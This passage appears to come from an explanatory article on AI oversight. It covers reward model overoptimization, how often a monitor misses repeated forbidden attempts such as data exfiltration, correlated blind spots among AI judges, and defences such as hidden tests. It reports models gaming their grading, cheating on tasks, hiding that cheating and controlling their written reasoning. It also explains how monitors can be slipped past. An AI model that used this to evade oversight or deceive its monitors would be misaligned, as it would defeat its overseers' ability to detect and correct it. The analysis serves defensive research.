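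A model's written reasoning may become less useful to monitors even if nobody penalises it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning and their ability to control what the written reasoning says. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

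Developers can also overlook such abilities. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, but the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

### How much selection can a score withstand?

When developers use a monitor's verdicts in training, the monitor acts as a reward model, which scores outputs so that training can favour the better ones. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Because their predictions are imperfect, strong selection for a high score eventually favours answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called overoptimization.

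Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, and checked whether the gold model also scored them highly.

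Their simplest method was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this selection moves the answers from what the language model would otherwise produce:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If d is the square root of the KL, the average gain in the gold score is

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

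The constant α measures how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly overoptimization eats into the benefit. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

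Under Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula, the answer the reward model scores highest out of 24 million would be no better than one chosen at random. They worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

They think two kinds of error are responsible. Some errors are random, so the highest-scoring answer owes part of its score to luck. With the simple kinds of noise they analysed, this makes the gain smaller than it looks but doesn't reverse it. The decline probably comes from the second kind, errors on answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

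Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d). From this, the researchers calculated that dividing the training into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each, would add βd ln k to the gain. They assumed that α and β stay constant between rounds, and did not test the prediction. Adding rounds resembles a platform retraining its classifier more often.

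"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) found that a larger language model did not overoptimize more, but it compared only two sizes. None of the models it tested could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and the paper warned that its formulas might fail for models that could. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2022.

Later work found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

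Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a reward model learns from M comparisons, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\mathrm{KL})}.$$

Selecting outputs with a reward model trained on M comparisons brings little further benefit, and risks overoptimization, once the KL divergence exceeds about ln M. Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the best gain by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M accounted for about 95–99% of the variation in the best gain. If monitors behave like these reward models, developers can't make a monitor safe to train against just by collecting more examples of cheating.

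### One miss in 500 attempts

A spam filter that misses 1% of spam is useful. Someone who would have received 500 spam emails gets five. Now suppose an AI agent makes 500 serious attempts to do something its developers have forbidden, such as copying confidential data to an outside server. If the monitor misses each attempt with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

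$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%.$$

To bring this below 1%, the monitor could miss only about one attempt in 50,000.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the agent repeats one method 500 times, the monitor may catch all of the attempts or none. If the monitor has a 1% chance of missing the method, there is a 1% chance that all 500 attempts succeed, and otherwise none do. The expected number of misses is still five, the same as if the misses were independent.

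An attempt that takes several steps gives the monitor several chances to catch it. Suppose copying the data takes five steps, the monitor misses each step 10% of the time, and catching any one stops the attempt. If the misses are independent, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, and the chance of any success in 500 attempts is about 0.5%. A monitor that is ten times worse at judging a single step can therefore offer far more protection, unless the same flaw makes it miss every step.

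The risk also depends on how many serious attempts the model makes. A model that makes one serious attempt per 10 million tasks would need 5 billion tasks to make 500. When misses are rare, halving the number of attempts reduces the risk about as much as halving the monitor's miss rate.

### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitor built from the same family as the model it checks may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

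In a larger group of 349 models, sharing a company or a basic architecture each raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points. A model marking other models' answers tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and its judge would get 50 of them wrong too. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, the judge would accept 30 wrong answers, rather than about 17 if they chose their wrong answers at random.

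In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and that Llama-3.1-70B had answered 67% correctly. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

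Choosing a monitor from another company may therefore help less than it seems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider comparison, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

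If two monitors each miss a share p of shortcuts and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

Two monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, they would miss 6%.

Adding more monitors doesn't help much either. A common formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is

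$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of those items may have been ambiguous, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation.

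A weaker monitor can make up for its lower accuracy by making different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of their majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better on their own, with 93.3%.

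All four studies measured ordinary mistakes on questions with known or agreed answers. Monitors that read an agent's logs have a different task, and their misses could be more or less correlated than those mistakes. Training a model against one monitor could also make matters worse, because the model may learn shortcuts that get past any other monitor with the same blind spots.

### Which platform defences carry over?

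Pooling evidence should work better for AI developers than for platforms. A platform must work out which accounts belong to one farm, whereas a developer knows which model produced each action and can combine the records from all copies of that model. A habit that is barely visible in one task may be obvious after 500. But pooling works poorly for rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in one task in 1,000 and each instance leaves only weak statistical traces, the developer needs about a million times as many tasks as for an agent that always cheats. Pooling also comes too late to prevent a single harmful action, which the monitor must recognise before the agent completes it.

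Signals that farms can't easily change, such as payment details, stay useful to platforms. For a developer, the closest equivalent is evidence not used in training, such as hidden tests, the model's internal activity, or a monitor reserved for final checks. A reserved monitor still loses some independence whenever developers act on its findings. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one the monitor flags least, they have used it for best-of-20 selection. By the formula above, that is a KL of about 2, far less than the 10 for choosing among 60,000. Repeated checks would add to it.

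A developer can also make shortcuts less rewarding. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 30% of the time, while a shortcut always passes the visible tests but the monitor catches it half the time. The shortcut then earns a reward more often than honest work. The developer could penalize detected shortcuts more heavily, but this also increases the benefit of hiding them. If the developer instead adds hidden tests that the shortcut fails, the shortcut earns no reward, whether or not the monitor catches it. Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams similarly reduces the reward for cheap AI-generated songs.

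AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger automatic safeguards or send a case to a person, much as S-CTS does with uncertain channels. A false alarm that pauses an agent for a few minutes usually does much less harm than wrongly terminating a channel, so a developer can set a lower threshold for flagging than a platform can. If agents took a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewing each false alarm for three minutes would take 50 hours, a full day's work for six or seven people. The reviewers would also have to understand the work well enough to tell an unusual solution from a shortcut, which may be harder than judging a video.

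### Why the analogy may be too pessimistic

A classifier can't change a farm operator's desire for money or influence, but an AI developer can try to train a model that has no tendency to cheat. If this succeeds, the monitor only has to catch occasional failures. There are signs that such training is working. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google says that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this behavior, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

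Developers can also study an unchanging copy of a model for as long as they like before they release it, whereas a platform never gets to examine a farm that has stopped adapting. In the Go experiments, the attackers had the advantage of studying an unchanging copy of KataGo. Here the defender has that advantage, and can try thousands of situations to find the ones in which the model cheats.

These advantages help only if developers use them and can trust their measurements. A fall in detected cheating could mean that a model cheats less or that it hides cheating better, as the drop in hacking-related terms did in Google's training run. Hidden tests can distinguish the two if the model has not learned to recognise them. Taylor and colleagues have been tracking the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems, and report that many are weakening, some faster than they expected.
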